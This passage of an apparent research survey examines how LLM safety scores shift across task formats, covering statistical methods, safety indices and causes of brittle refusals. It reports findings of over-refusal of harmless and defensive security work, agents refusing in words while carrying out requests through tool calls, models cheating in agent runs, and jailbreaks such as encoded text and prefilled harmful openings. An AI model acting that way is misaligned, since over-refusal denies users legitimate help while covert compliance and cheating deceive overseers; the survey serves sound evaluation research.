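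Holm's method can be too strict for an exploratory search through dozens of combinations of model and task. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant, and Gringras used it to compare individual models on each benchmark. With either method, the evaluator should decide which comparisons to group together before seeing the results, because almost any correction has little effect when the group is small enough.

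### Showing that a task makes little difference

A non-significant result doesn't show that two tasks give the same result, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. To support a claim of no important change, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. This starts with a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The tasks count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

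Gringras chose the 2-point margin as the smallest difference that might plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. The 90% interval was −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for the multi-agent scaffold. Both intervals exclude zero and stay within the margin, so the effects are statistically significant but too small to matter by this standard.

The equivalence holds only for the average, however. This table shows the change on each benchmark in points, with the 90% interval in brackets:

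| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3) | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (−1.1 to 1.7) | +2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) | +4.1 (3.2 to 5.1) |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to 0.3) |

Only four of the eight results are equivalent to direct use. ReAct did worst on XSTest and OR-Bench, the only part of the test that measures refusals, and the average alone does not show this. Evaluators should therefore test equivalence for each benchmark or task separately.

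Small benchmarks can rarely establish equivalence. If 10% of items change label, with equal numbers changing in each direction, the 90% interval for 200 items extends about 3.7 points either side of zero, well outside a 2-point margin. Bringing the interval within that margin would take almost 700 items.

A margin in percentage points can also be too generous for rare harms. A rise in attack success from 1% to 2.5% would fall within a 2-point margin, but the model would be fulfilling two and a half times as many harmful requests. For serious harms, it seems better to limit the ratio as well.

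### Trying other defensible analyses

Even a fixed plan involves decisions that could reasonably have gone another way, such as how to treat answers from which the scoring program cannot extract a choice. When Gringras counted these answers as unsafe, ReAct lowered Gemini's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks by 1.6 points. With them excluded, ReAct raised the score by 0.6 points. For Opus 4.6 under map-reduce, excluding them reduced the loss from 14.7 points to 10.7.

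A specification curve repeats the analysis under every combination of such choices to show how much they affect the result. Gringras ran 18 analyses, combining three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models and the two ways of handling unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly reduced safety in all 18. The multi-agent effect was significant in 15 and the ReAct effect in 12.

A broader set of 384 analyses varied nine choices and gave less consistent results. Map-reduce lowered safety in 249 of the 256 analyses that included it. The multi-agent scaffold, which slightly lowered safety in the main analysis, significantly improved it in about 74% of the broader analyses. Its average effect therefore depends too much on the analyst's choices to support a claim in either direction.

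None of these analyses can reveal a faulty scorer, because they all use the same labels.

### What to report

The main result should be a table with a row for each model and a column for each task. Gringras proposes something similar for scaffolds, a scorecard that shows each safety benchmark under each way of running the model and deliberately gives no overall score. For a task shift, readers also need:

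- the full instruction for each task, including the system prompt and every wording
- the number of items, any exclusions and the number of unreadable answers
- the four paired counts for each model
- the scorer's sensitivity and specificity in each task, with both the observed and corrected rates
- the results for harmless items
- whether the test covered the model alone or a product with filters.

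If the report includes an average, the worst task should appear beside it. These two invented models show why:

| Model | Direct answer | Summary | Translation | Agent work | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3% | 4% | 31% | 10% | 31% |
| B | 10% | 9% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Models A and B both give harmful answers 10% of the time on average, but a company building an agent should prefer B, and one that only needs summaries should prefer A.

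The worst result tends to overstate the true rate, because the highest of several noisy figures is often high partly by chance. If a model's true rate were 10% in all four tasks and each test had 100 items, its worst observed rate would average about 13%. Retesting the worst task on new items would show how much of the excess is real.

Gringras also recommends the number needed to harm, a figure from medicine that is 1 divided by the increase in the unsafe rate. Map-reduce raised that rate by 7.3 percentage points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The figure is easy to understand, but it depends on the mix of questions, and was 5 for TruthfulQA and 12 for BBQ. It doesn't show how often a product's users would encounter a problem unless they ask similar questions.

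### How reliable is a combined score?

A combined safety score is useful for comparing models only if the comparison would hold up with different benchmarks and scaffolds. Gringras measured this with a generalizability coefficient:

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here σ²_model is the variance in the models' underlying average scores, and σ²_error is the variance from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the test. A value of 1 means the differences between models would carry over fully to another set of tests, and 0 means they are all noise.

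The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. It was based on only five models and varied widely with the benchmarks and method used. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised it to 0.58, and a method that could include Gemini gave 0.37. Gringras projects that even using 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds, instead of four of each, would raise it only to 0.51.

This result gives no grounds for relying on this particular score when deciding whether to release a model. It does not prove that combined scores are unreliable, since the interval includes values that most testers would consider good. The coefficient also depends on which models are in the test. Adding a few very unsafe models would raise the coefficient without making the score better at separating the leading models.

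### What safety benchmarks have in common

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at UK AISI, examined combined scores with far more models. In August 2026 they published results for 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates a model's ability and the properties of each item together:

$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

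*θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. With *a* = 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty has about an 88% chance.

The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for common factors behind the results, using the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%:

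- Refusal strictness accounts for HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, a benchmark of harmful requests in unusual styles. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, runs in the opposite direction.
- Truthfulness links TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer.
- Contextual harm links AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a health benchmark.

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so averaging them counts much the same behaviour twice. Both correlated strongly and negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can therefore raise its simple average across the eight benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

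The evidence against a single factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly these three. One of the researchers' methods for choosing the number of factors favoured two, and they say they cannot clearly decide between two and three. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC score answers by phrase matching, so "contextual harm" may partly be an effect of the scorer. Do-Not-Answer is meant to test refusals but grouped with TruthfulQA instead of HarmBench, which shows that a benchmark's stated purpose is a poor guide to what it measures.

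Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed item response theory. For example, there are far fewer models than exam candidates. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the standard version of the method to half of their models, the 25 AdvBench items that seemed to separate models best kept only 28% of that power in the other half. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised the figure to 68%.

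If those difficulties can be managed, the method could reduce the number of items needed to test models under task shifts. About ten items, chosen one at a time according to the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. But an item's difficulty may change when a model summarises it, so evaluators would have to estimate the item properties again for each task. All eight benchmarks score written replies, so the study does not show whether safety in multiple-choice or agent tasks would form a factor of its own.

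### The case for an index

Despite such problems, Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 to help people choose a model and to give the industry a common baseline. A published index is useful because few buyers have time to compare dozens of models on separate benchmarks. Without one, many would rely on a developer's favourite result or invent their own average. An index at least applies the same tests and weights to every model.

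This index's narrow scope also makes it easier to defend than an average of unrelated properties. All five of its evaluations concern refusals, and one adds common techniques for getting around refusals. But the index covers essentially one task format, responding to a request, so a high score is not evidence that a model will be safe as an agent or handle harmful text well when summarising it. Artificial Analysis lists malicious tool calls and sycophancy among the areas for later versions.

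The ranking of models also depends on the index's weights, which favour refusing harmful requests over answering harmless ones. For example, if one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and answers 95%, the second scores higher with equal weights, by 90 to 82.5. If refusing harmful requests counts three times as much, the first scores higher, by 88.75 to 87.5. Both rankings are valid but suit different users.

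Test conditions also differ between models. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. These setups reflect what a determined user could do with each model, but a company that plans to add its own filter to an open model can't treat the ranking as a comparison of finished products.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, by contrast, shows each model's results on up to 17 benchmarks separately. In December 2026, it listed a 5.7% chance that one attempt would break Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards against chemical misuse, and reported that the model cheated in 8.0% of agent runs on ordinary tasks. An average of those two figures would have no clear meaning. But separate results are harder to compare, especially as Neon has results for 8 benchmarks and GPT-6.2 Astra has results for 16.

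Combining results can hide differences even within one benchmark. Ai2, a research institute, reports that results on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts mostly reflect safety, while results on its harmless prompts are more closely associated with general reasoning.

Scale AI uses a compromise for FORTRESS, the benchmark behind one part of the Artificial Analysis index. The company ranks models by how much potentially harmful content they produce and prints the over-refusal score in brackets beside that result. An evaluator could use the same layout for a task shift, ranking models on the task the product will perform and showing their scores on the other tasks next to it.

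## Why a model can refuse in one task and comply in another

A model that refuses a harmful request but agrees to summarise it may have failed to detect the harm, detected it and answered anyway, or followed a rule that allows summaries. More safety training might help in the first two cases, but the third may not need fixing. Researchers have proposed several causes, but much of the evidence comes from jailbreaks rather than ordinary task shifts.

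### Safety training may not reach the new task

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes a cause called mismatched generalisation. A model pretrained on a huge and varied body of text picks up abilities that its narrower safety training never covers. If a prompt relies on one of these abilities, the model can do the task but may not have learned to refuse it.

One clear example is encoded text. GPT-4 fulfilled 34% of 32 harmful requests when they were encoded, compared with 3% in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it could not understand them. A more capable model can therefore be less safe in a particular task. Asking for the content as an encyclopedia article, a more ordinary change, raised GPT-4's rate from 3% to 38% but left Claude v1.3's at zero.

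If this explanation is right, refusals should weaken as a task moves away from the safety training data, and adding safety examples in the new task should restore them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm it only indirectly, because they had no access to the inner workings of GPT-4 or Claude. Researchers who don't know what the safety training contained may call a task "far from the training data" only because the model failed to refuse.

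### Practice at being useful

According to Fu and colleagues, developers use examples from many language tasks, including summarising and translating, to teach models to follow instructions, but safety training consists mostly of questions and answers. They suggest that models may therefore learn to put usefulness ahead of safety in some tasks.

Safety training usually involves short texts, so Fu and colleagues compared harmful documents of different lengths. They took 1,000 of the longest harmful answers in BeaverTails, 1,000 of the shortest and 1,000 at random. The models refused to summarize short documents more often than long ones, and most other tasks showed the same pattern. The exceptions were correcting capital letters and predicting the next sentence, which Fu and colleagues suggest are rare in instruction training.

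The length result fits the explanation, but long documents may also differ in content or contain a smaller proportion of harmful material. The differences between tasks fit less well. Translation is a standard part of instruction training, yet Llama 2 refused it more than any other task. If correcting capitals is rare in that training, Llama 2 should have tended to refuse it, but on the varied topics it complied with this task more often than with any other except summarising.

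In another experiment, Llama 2 worked on an unrelated text before being asked to translate one of the most harmful documents in the same conversation. Its translation rate for these documents rose from 2.3% to 43.9% when the earlier text was harmless, and to 39.6% when it was very harmful. Fu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards usefulness that persists once it starts, but say they have no direct way to measure the trade-off. The result shows that willingness to help can carry over between tasks, but not that unbalanced training caused this.

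### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the base models, which had no such training, by measuring how differently each pair would continue the same harmful answer:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

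Here *x* is the harmful request, *y*₍<k₎ is the part of the answer before token *k*, and each π gives a model's probabilities for the next token. *D*ₖ is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

Starting an answer with a refusal is often enough to make the rest of it safe, even in a model without safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but this fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the researchers started its answer with a stock refusal. Conversely, when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

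Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People rarely write answers that start to help and then refuse. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it also rarely produces a harmful opening that training could penalise. When they trained Llama 2 on 256 examples that switched from a harmful opening to a refusal, the 42.1% rate fell to 2.8%.

Shallow alignment predicts fewer refusals when a task requires the answer to start in a certain way, such as with a tool call or a multiple-choice letter. Epifantsev and colleagues found that refusals dropped when they required a single letter, which fits this prediction. However, the drop also fits what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, in which the instruction to follow a format conflicts with the training to refuse.

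Shallow alignment explains less about the difference between summarising and translating. The model can open with an apology in either task, yet Llama 2 refused one far more often than the other. Qi and colleagues tested only Llama 2 and Gemma models, and did not test them on ordinary language tasks.

### Attention and internal separation

*SG-Bench* attributes poor results on new tasks mainly to a shift in attention. The researchers estimated how strongly each word influenced a model's output. For a direct request, the most influential words were in the request itself. When they added a jailbreak or multiple-choice instructions, more of the influence came from the surrounding text.

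They show this only for a few examples. Any long instruction will probably get some attention, even when the model then refuses. Comparing refused and fulfilled requests with equally long instructions would be a better test.

They also measured how well four models separated harmful from harmless replies internally. For each model, they divided the average distance between a reply and the centre of its own group by the distance between the two centres. A lower ratio means clearer separation. The table also gives the failure rates on the two discriminative tasks.

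| Model | Distance ratio | Multiple choice | Safety judgement | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 1.67 | 46.60% | 36.85% | 41.72% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.63 | 56.24% | 26.66% | 41.45% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.45 | 15.39% | 40.43% | 27.91% |
| InternLM2 7B Chat | 1.29 | 15.81% | 15.19% | 15.50% |

The models with clearer separation had lower average failure rates, but with only four models, there is a 1 in 24 probability of getting this order by chance. The pattern also disappears when the tasks are considered separately. Mistral had the second-best separation ratio but the worst safety judgements, so the evidence that internal separation improves judgement is weak.

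### Detecting harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined models' activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text. When a model complied with a harmful request, its activations at the end of the user's instruction resembled those for harmful requests it refused. Just before the answer began, its activations looked more like those for harmless requests it answered. Activations at the end of the instruction seemed to reflect harmfulness, while those just before the answer seemed to reflect the decision to refuse.

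Zhao and colleagues then changed the model's activations directly. They asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for harmful requests changed the answer to "Certainly", while shifting them towards the pattern for refusals generally left it at "No". In Llama 2, the directions of these two shifts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean that they were identical.

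In a comment on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that "No" is not a refusal to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may trigger words associated with refusing, so it may not represent a decision to decline.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found the same separation across 15 models. They looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered, and calculated

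$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

where π_AB is the probability that model A's harm score is higher for a prompt it refused than for one it answered, and π_BA is the same for model B. If the scores depend only on the prompt, Π is 0. If each score follows its own model's decisions, Π is positive. The median was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the answer.

However, the early score may reflect little more than suspicious wording. At the same false-alarm rate, Zhao and colleagues' method caught 23% of harmful prompts reworded to look less harmful, while the models themselves refused 32%. Training the method on 20 times more examples barely improved it. Other detectors that Mishra and colleagues built from the same activations did better, but only about as well as classifiers that used the text alone. If a summarising instruction makes a prompt look less harmful,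 detection could weaken along with refusal.

Other experiments support the separation in different ways:

- Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed about 0.001% of a model's weights or less. This sharply reduced harmful answers but largely preserved the ability to detect and explain harm. The altered models sometimes refused even to explain why a request was harmful until the researchers supplied the start of an answer, so refusal can hide an ability that is still there.
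- Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found separate harm and refusal directions in five model families. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal, some the harm signal and some both. Training Llama 3.1 8B to activate the two together cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67.
- In *SafeDepth* (2026), a model's activations indicated danger for 62 of 200 harmful prompts that it still answered harmfully.
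- *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often models correctly identified a harm but still gave harmful guidance. The rate ranged from 4% for trafficking to 79% for surveillance.

Some cases in which a model appears to detect harm but still comply may be scoring errors. Mishra and colleagues report an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that a phrase search had counted as answers. Only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals with unusual wording.

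Maskey and colleagues come closest to testing a task shift. Llama 3.1 8B's activations formed a separate cluster for each of twelve tasks. Harmless items that the model refused stayed within their task's cluster instead of moving towards the refused harmful items. This suggests that the process leading to refusal is partly specific to each task. But different instructions would produce different activations even if that process were the same across tasks, so the clusters alone do not show why refusals vary.

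A model that represents harm and refusal separately could detect harm and still comply. This does not explain why summarising would weaken the link between detecting harm and refusing, and gaps in training could still be the cause.

### A different rule for the new task

The model may also be following a reasonable rule that treats the two tasks differently. OpenAI's rules, for example, allow a model to summarise some requests that it must refuse to answer. A drop in refusals is therefore a sign of brittle alignment (safe behaviour that fails to carry over to a new task) only if the model should have refused in the new task too.

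A model following such a rule should restate harmful text but refuse to add to it. GPT-5.2 fits this in that it complied more often with requests to translate and summarise, but it also produced more harmful outputs than GPT-4 Turbo when extending texts. Llama 2 fits poorly because it refused to name the topic of a harmful document more often than it refused to summarise one.

Models also refuse legitimate security work in ways that are hard to explain by a sensible rule. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 43.8% of requests for help with making systems more secure and 18.9% of requests for help with responding to security incidents. Refusals seemed to depend on how close a request's meaning was to harmful content, even though the work was defensive.

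Recent models may plausibly be following a reasonable rule when they comply with some requests for summaries and translations. Such a rule does not explain why agents carry out harmful requests that the same models refuse in chat, because using a tool makes the harm more direct.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The best test would start with one base model and train several versions that differ in a single respect. Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison of refusal training and safe completions is a template for this. Each version would receive matched harmful and harmless items as direct requests, summaries, translations, multiple-choice questions and agent tasks.

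| Proposed cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation | Spread the same number of safety examples across several tasks | Refusals of harmful items rise in those tasks, but less in tasks left out of the training |
| Training imbalance | Add harmless summarising examples and keep the safety examples the same | Refusals of harmful summaries fall |
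| Shallow alignment | Train one version to refuse partway through an answer, then test fixed and free openings | The version refuses almost as often with a fixed opening as with a free one |
| Attention shift | Lengthen the instruction without changing its meaning | Refusals fall as the instruction gets longer |
| A different rule | Vary whether the task restates the text or adds usable help | The model restates but refuses to add help, whatever the format |

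Researchers should measure the harm and refusal signals in each task. If the harm signal stays equally strong while the refusal signal falls, the model is probably detecting the harm but not acting on it. If both fall, it may be missing the harm. Running a text classifier on the same prompts would show whether the harm signal reflects anything beyond the wording.

For models whose activations are not available, *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) proposes scoring the answers with two judge calls. One checks whether an answer shows awareness of the specific danger, and the other checks whether it withholds the requested help. An answer that names the danger but still helps counts as "informed compliance", and a refusal that shows no awareness of the danger counts as "blind refusal". However, a missing warning is weak evidence that the model missed the danger, because a faithful translation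 leaves no room for one.

The training comparisons require a base model and the means to train it, but evaluators who can only send prompts can still vary the opening, the length of the instruction and whether the task provides new help.

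## Telling a real safety gain from a gain on one test format

When a new model or training method raises the score on a benchmark's original task, the model may have become safer in general, learned to handle only that kind of test, or started refusing more requests of every kind. To find out which, an evaluator has to test the old and new models on other tasks and on harmless items.

### Two models and at least two tasks

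In this design, evaluators test an old and a new model on the original task and on one or more held-out tasks, which the developer kept out of the safety training. Both models get the same matched items, including harmless ones, and the same scorer judges their answers within each task. Outsiders rarely know what the training contained, so they may have to ask the developer or use several very different tasks.

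The old model also has to stay the same throughout, but a provider may change the model behind an online service. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that item response theory can detect such changes.

These invented results show the main patterns:

| Model | Unsafe answers, original task | Unsafe answers, held-out task | Harmless items completed, original task | Harmless items completed, held-out task |
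|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| New model, general gain | 10% | 18% | 95% | 94% |
| New model, gain in one format | 10% | 39% | 95% | 95% |
| New model, blanket refusal | 4% | 5% | 55% | 50% |

Someone who saw only the original task's unsafe answers would choose the model that refuses almost half of all harmless requests.

Differences in percentage points can mislead when the old model failed much more often in one task than in the other. It helps to calculate the share of the old model's failures that the new model removes as well:

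$$R_t=\frac{u_{\text{old},t}-u_{\text{new},t}}{u_{\text{old},t}}$$

Here *u* is the share of unsafe answers in task *t*. The general gain removes 67% of the unsafe answers in the original task and 55% in the held-out task. The gain in one format also removes 67% in the original task, but only 2.5% in the held-out task.

Real models can differ this much. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, the instruction is to put down a knife, but the only free space is a child's toy box. The models received the same information about the danger in every setting, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm.

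In chat, Qwen3.8-27B chose the unsafe action in 42% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 2%. In the robot-control simulator, the rates were 90% and 80%. A company that replaced Qwen with DeepSeek would therefore remove 95% of the failures in chat but only 11% of those in the simulator. Chat results were misleading for only some models. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and the three proprietary models together showed no measurable increase. But the safest models also showed signs of being too cautious in harmless versions of the tasks.

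### What harmless items add

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the whole design to Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The researchers sent each copy 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, first in plain text and then with the letters disguised. Disguising text is a jailbreak technique rather than an ordinary task shift, but the comparison works the same way.

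| Training stage | Plain text, harmful refused | Plain text, harmless refused | Disguised, harmful refused | Disguised, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 100% | 45% | 99% | 79% |
| Learning from preferred answers | 96% | 17% | 90% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 96% | 16% | 94% | 48% |

The final model refused 94% of the disguised harmful requests, down from 99% for the first model, but this drop is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). Zhang and colleagues instead subtract the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones. From the first model to the final one, this difference rose by 26 percentage points for disguised text (95% confidence interval 14 to 38) and by 25 points for plain text.

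The gain therefore carried over almost completely, but it did not bring the new task up to the standard of the original. The difference was still 34 points smaller for disguised text than for plain text, about the same shortfall as at the start.

It is less clear that Tülu 3 became better at recognising harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth's measures can be calculated from the table, with a standard adjustment for rates of 100%. The model's ability to separate harmful from harmless requests, *d*′, stayed at about 2.7 in plain text and rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6 in disguised text. Its reluctance to refuse, *c*, rose much more, from −1.2 to −0.4 in plain text and from −1.5 to −0.7 in disguised text. The later training seems mainly to have made the model more reluctant to refuse. That still benefits users, because the model answers more harmless requests with little loss of safety. These estimates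 are imprecise because several rates are close to 100% and each is based on 100 requests.

Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of blanket refusal. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the disguised harmful requests and 99% of the disguised harmless ones, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. A benchmark with only harmful requests would rank Llama higher, even though its refusals no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

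Much of Llama's tendency to refuse harmless requests came from the instructions around the text. When the researchers used the same instructions with undisguised text, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests, up from 10% without the instructions. For Qwen, the instructions made almost no difference. An evaluator who sees refusals of harmless requests rise in a held-out task should try other wordings of the instructions before attributing the increase to the task.

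Models may also refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones when the text is not disguised. In *SSP-Bench (2026)*, which generates new test items, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% for safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless requests.

### Training models on the test answers

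Wang, Teng and colleagues ran a small experiment in *Fake Alignment* to test whether better open answers lead to better multiple-choice answers. They trained two of the models that had done worst on multiple choice on the 75 test questions, using the text of each safe option as the target answer. They then repeated the open-ended and multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Open questions, before → after | Multiple choice, before → after |
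|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2 6B | 85.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 29.3% |
| MOSS-SFT | 94.7% → 100% | 10.7% → 6.7% |

The researchers call the changes in multiple choice almost negligible and conclude that improving one aspect of safety is far from adequate. The first claim doesn't fit ChatGLM2 well, because its multiple-choice score rose by 12 points, nearly as much as the 14.7 points it gained on open questions.

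The researchers' claim has more support when the comparison uses the share of failures removed. ChatGLM2's failures fell from 11 to 0 on open questions but only from 62 to 53 in multiple choice, a drop of about 15%. Both descriptions are correct, which is a good reason to report the counts.

With 75 questions, the multiple-choice gain may also be partly chance. The researchers don't report how many answers improved and how many got worse. By McNemar's exact test, a net gain of nine questions is significant at the 5% level only if at most four answers got worse.

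The gain also doesn't necessarily reflect better judgement. Random guessing would score 25% under the test's two-order rule, and ChatGLM2 moved from below that level to slightly above it. If it had just stopped favouring one position and started guessing, its score would have risen by about 8 points.

MOSS provides an even weaker test because it had only four failures on open-ended questions to correct. Even if the whole gain had carried over, its multiple-choice score would have risen by about 5 points. The score instead fell by three questions, which could easily be chance.

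The most informative result is that both models still failed most of the multiple-choice questions after memorizing the safe answers, even though the correct options contained the memorized text. This is good evidence that a model can score perfectly on open-ended questions and still choose poorly on multiple-choice ones, but weaker evidence about ordinary safety training, which does not use the test's own answers.

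### Misbehaviour that chat tests miss

The restriction of a safety gain to chat would be more serious if the model still misbehaved when writing code or acting as an agent. For example, according to Gringras, research by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on training at Anthropic found that safety training based on human feedback did not prevent emergent misalignment when a model moved from chat to agent work. Emergent misalignment means that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in unrelated situations.

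In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem under simpler conditions. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. This training also made it give harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions. They then tried to undo the effect by training the model on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat.

The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure-code training, the rate was about ten times higher but still only 0.41%, or roughly ten answers in 2,400. The original GPT-4o gave none with the same prompt, so the prompt alone does not explain the repaired model's misaligned answers.

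The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the insecure code with the harmless chat examples instead of training on one after the other. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the Python prompt, and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time. Without that prompt, even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%.

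Only the instructions around the questions changed, so the standard tests had missed a problem. However, the researchers had deliberately trained the models on bad examples, so the percentages do not measure how often ordinary models have this problem.

The cue can also be a topic. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a message about being bored on a fishing trip, and never when the message was about a road trip. Held-out tasks should therefore include some that resemble the training data most likely to have taught bad behaviour. For a model trained heavily on programming, that could mean asking ordinary safety questions in a code format.

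Even in agent tests, a better refusal rate may not mean safer actions. In *Mind the GAP*, all six models sometimes refused a request in words while carrying it out through a tool call. This happened 219 times even with system prompts that stressed safety. Adding controls on what the agents were allowed to do reduced information leaks in all six models but did not detectably reduce attempts to make forbidden calls. An evaluator who measured only leaks would have overstated how much the agents' behaviour improved.

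### Changes in ability

Before attributing a gain to better safety, the evaluator should check whether the new model has become worse at the task. In another of Zhang and colleagues' disguises, Mistral 7B refused every request, harmful or harmless, because it could not read the text. A test with only harmful requests would have given it a perfect safety score. The other three models could read the text, and refused between 6% and 41% of the harmless requests.

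Evaluators can also mistake a gain in ability for a gain in safety. Gringras cites research showing that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with scores on general capability tests. A new model might pick the safe option more often because it follows multiple-choice instructions better, or give more truthful answers because it knows more.

Both models therefore need the same capability control in every task. If the new model also improves by 15 points on multiple-choice science questions, a 15-point gain in multiple-choice safety is weak evidence of better safety training.

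A model can fail a safety test even when it recognizes the danger. In *SayDo*, the models pointed out the hazard before acting in 73% of unsafe runs. The figure was 55% in robot control and other step-by-step settings, although the classifier used to detect these statements had less text to work with there.

### Leaked test items

If the new model's training data contained the benchmark, its score can rise without any wider improvement. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models (2025)* measured this effect on six capability benchmarks. One version of Qwen2.5 7B was trained on 15,000 unrelated examples, and another on 10,000 such examples plus three copies of every benchmark question. The second version averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for the first.

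These were mostly mathematics tests, so evaluators cannot use the 10.8-point difference to correct safety scores. Leakage could have a larger effect on a safety benchmark if a model can pass many items by learning one standard refusal. The *Fake Alignment* experiment comes closer to showing how leakage affects safety scores, since training on the test answers raised both models' scores to 100%.

The best control is a set of new items on the same kinds of harm, written after the new model's training data was collected. If the gain is 20 points on the published items and 3 on the new ones, a plausible cause is that the published items leaked into the training data. Comparing the old model's scores on the two sets shows whether the new items are harder.

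Agreement between model rankings on old and new items is less useful for detecting leakage. Results on the established WildGuard test correlated at 0.68 with results on *SSP-Bench*'s newly generated items, whereas the correlation for the LlamaGuard-1 test was −0.06. Leaked items could raise every model's score by a similar amount without changing the ranking, so a high correlation does not rule out leakage. A low correlation may occur without leakage if the tests measure different things.

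Changing the task doesn't remove the need for new test items, because a model that has memorised a harmful request along with a refusal may also recognise the request in a summarising task.

### Stock wording

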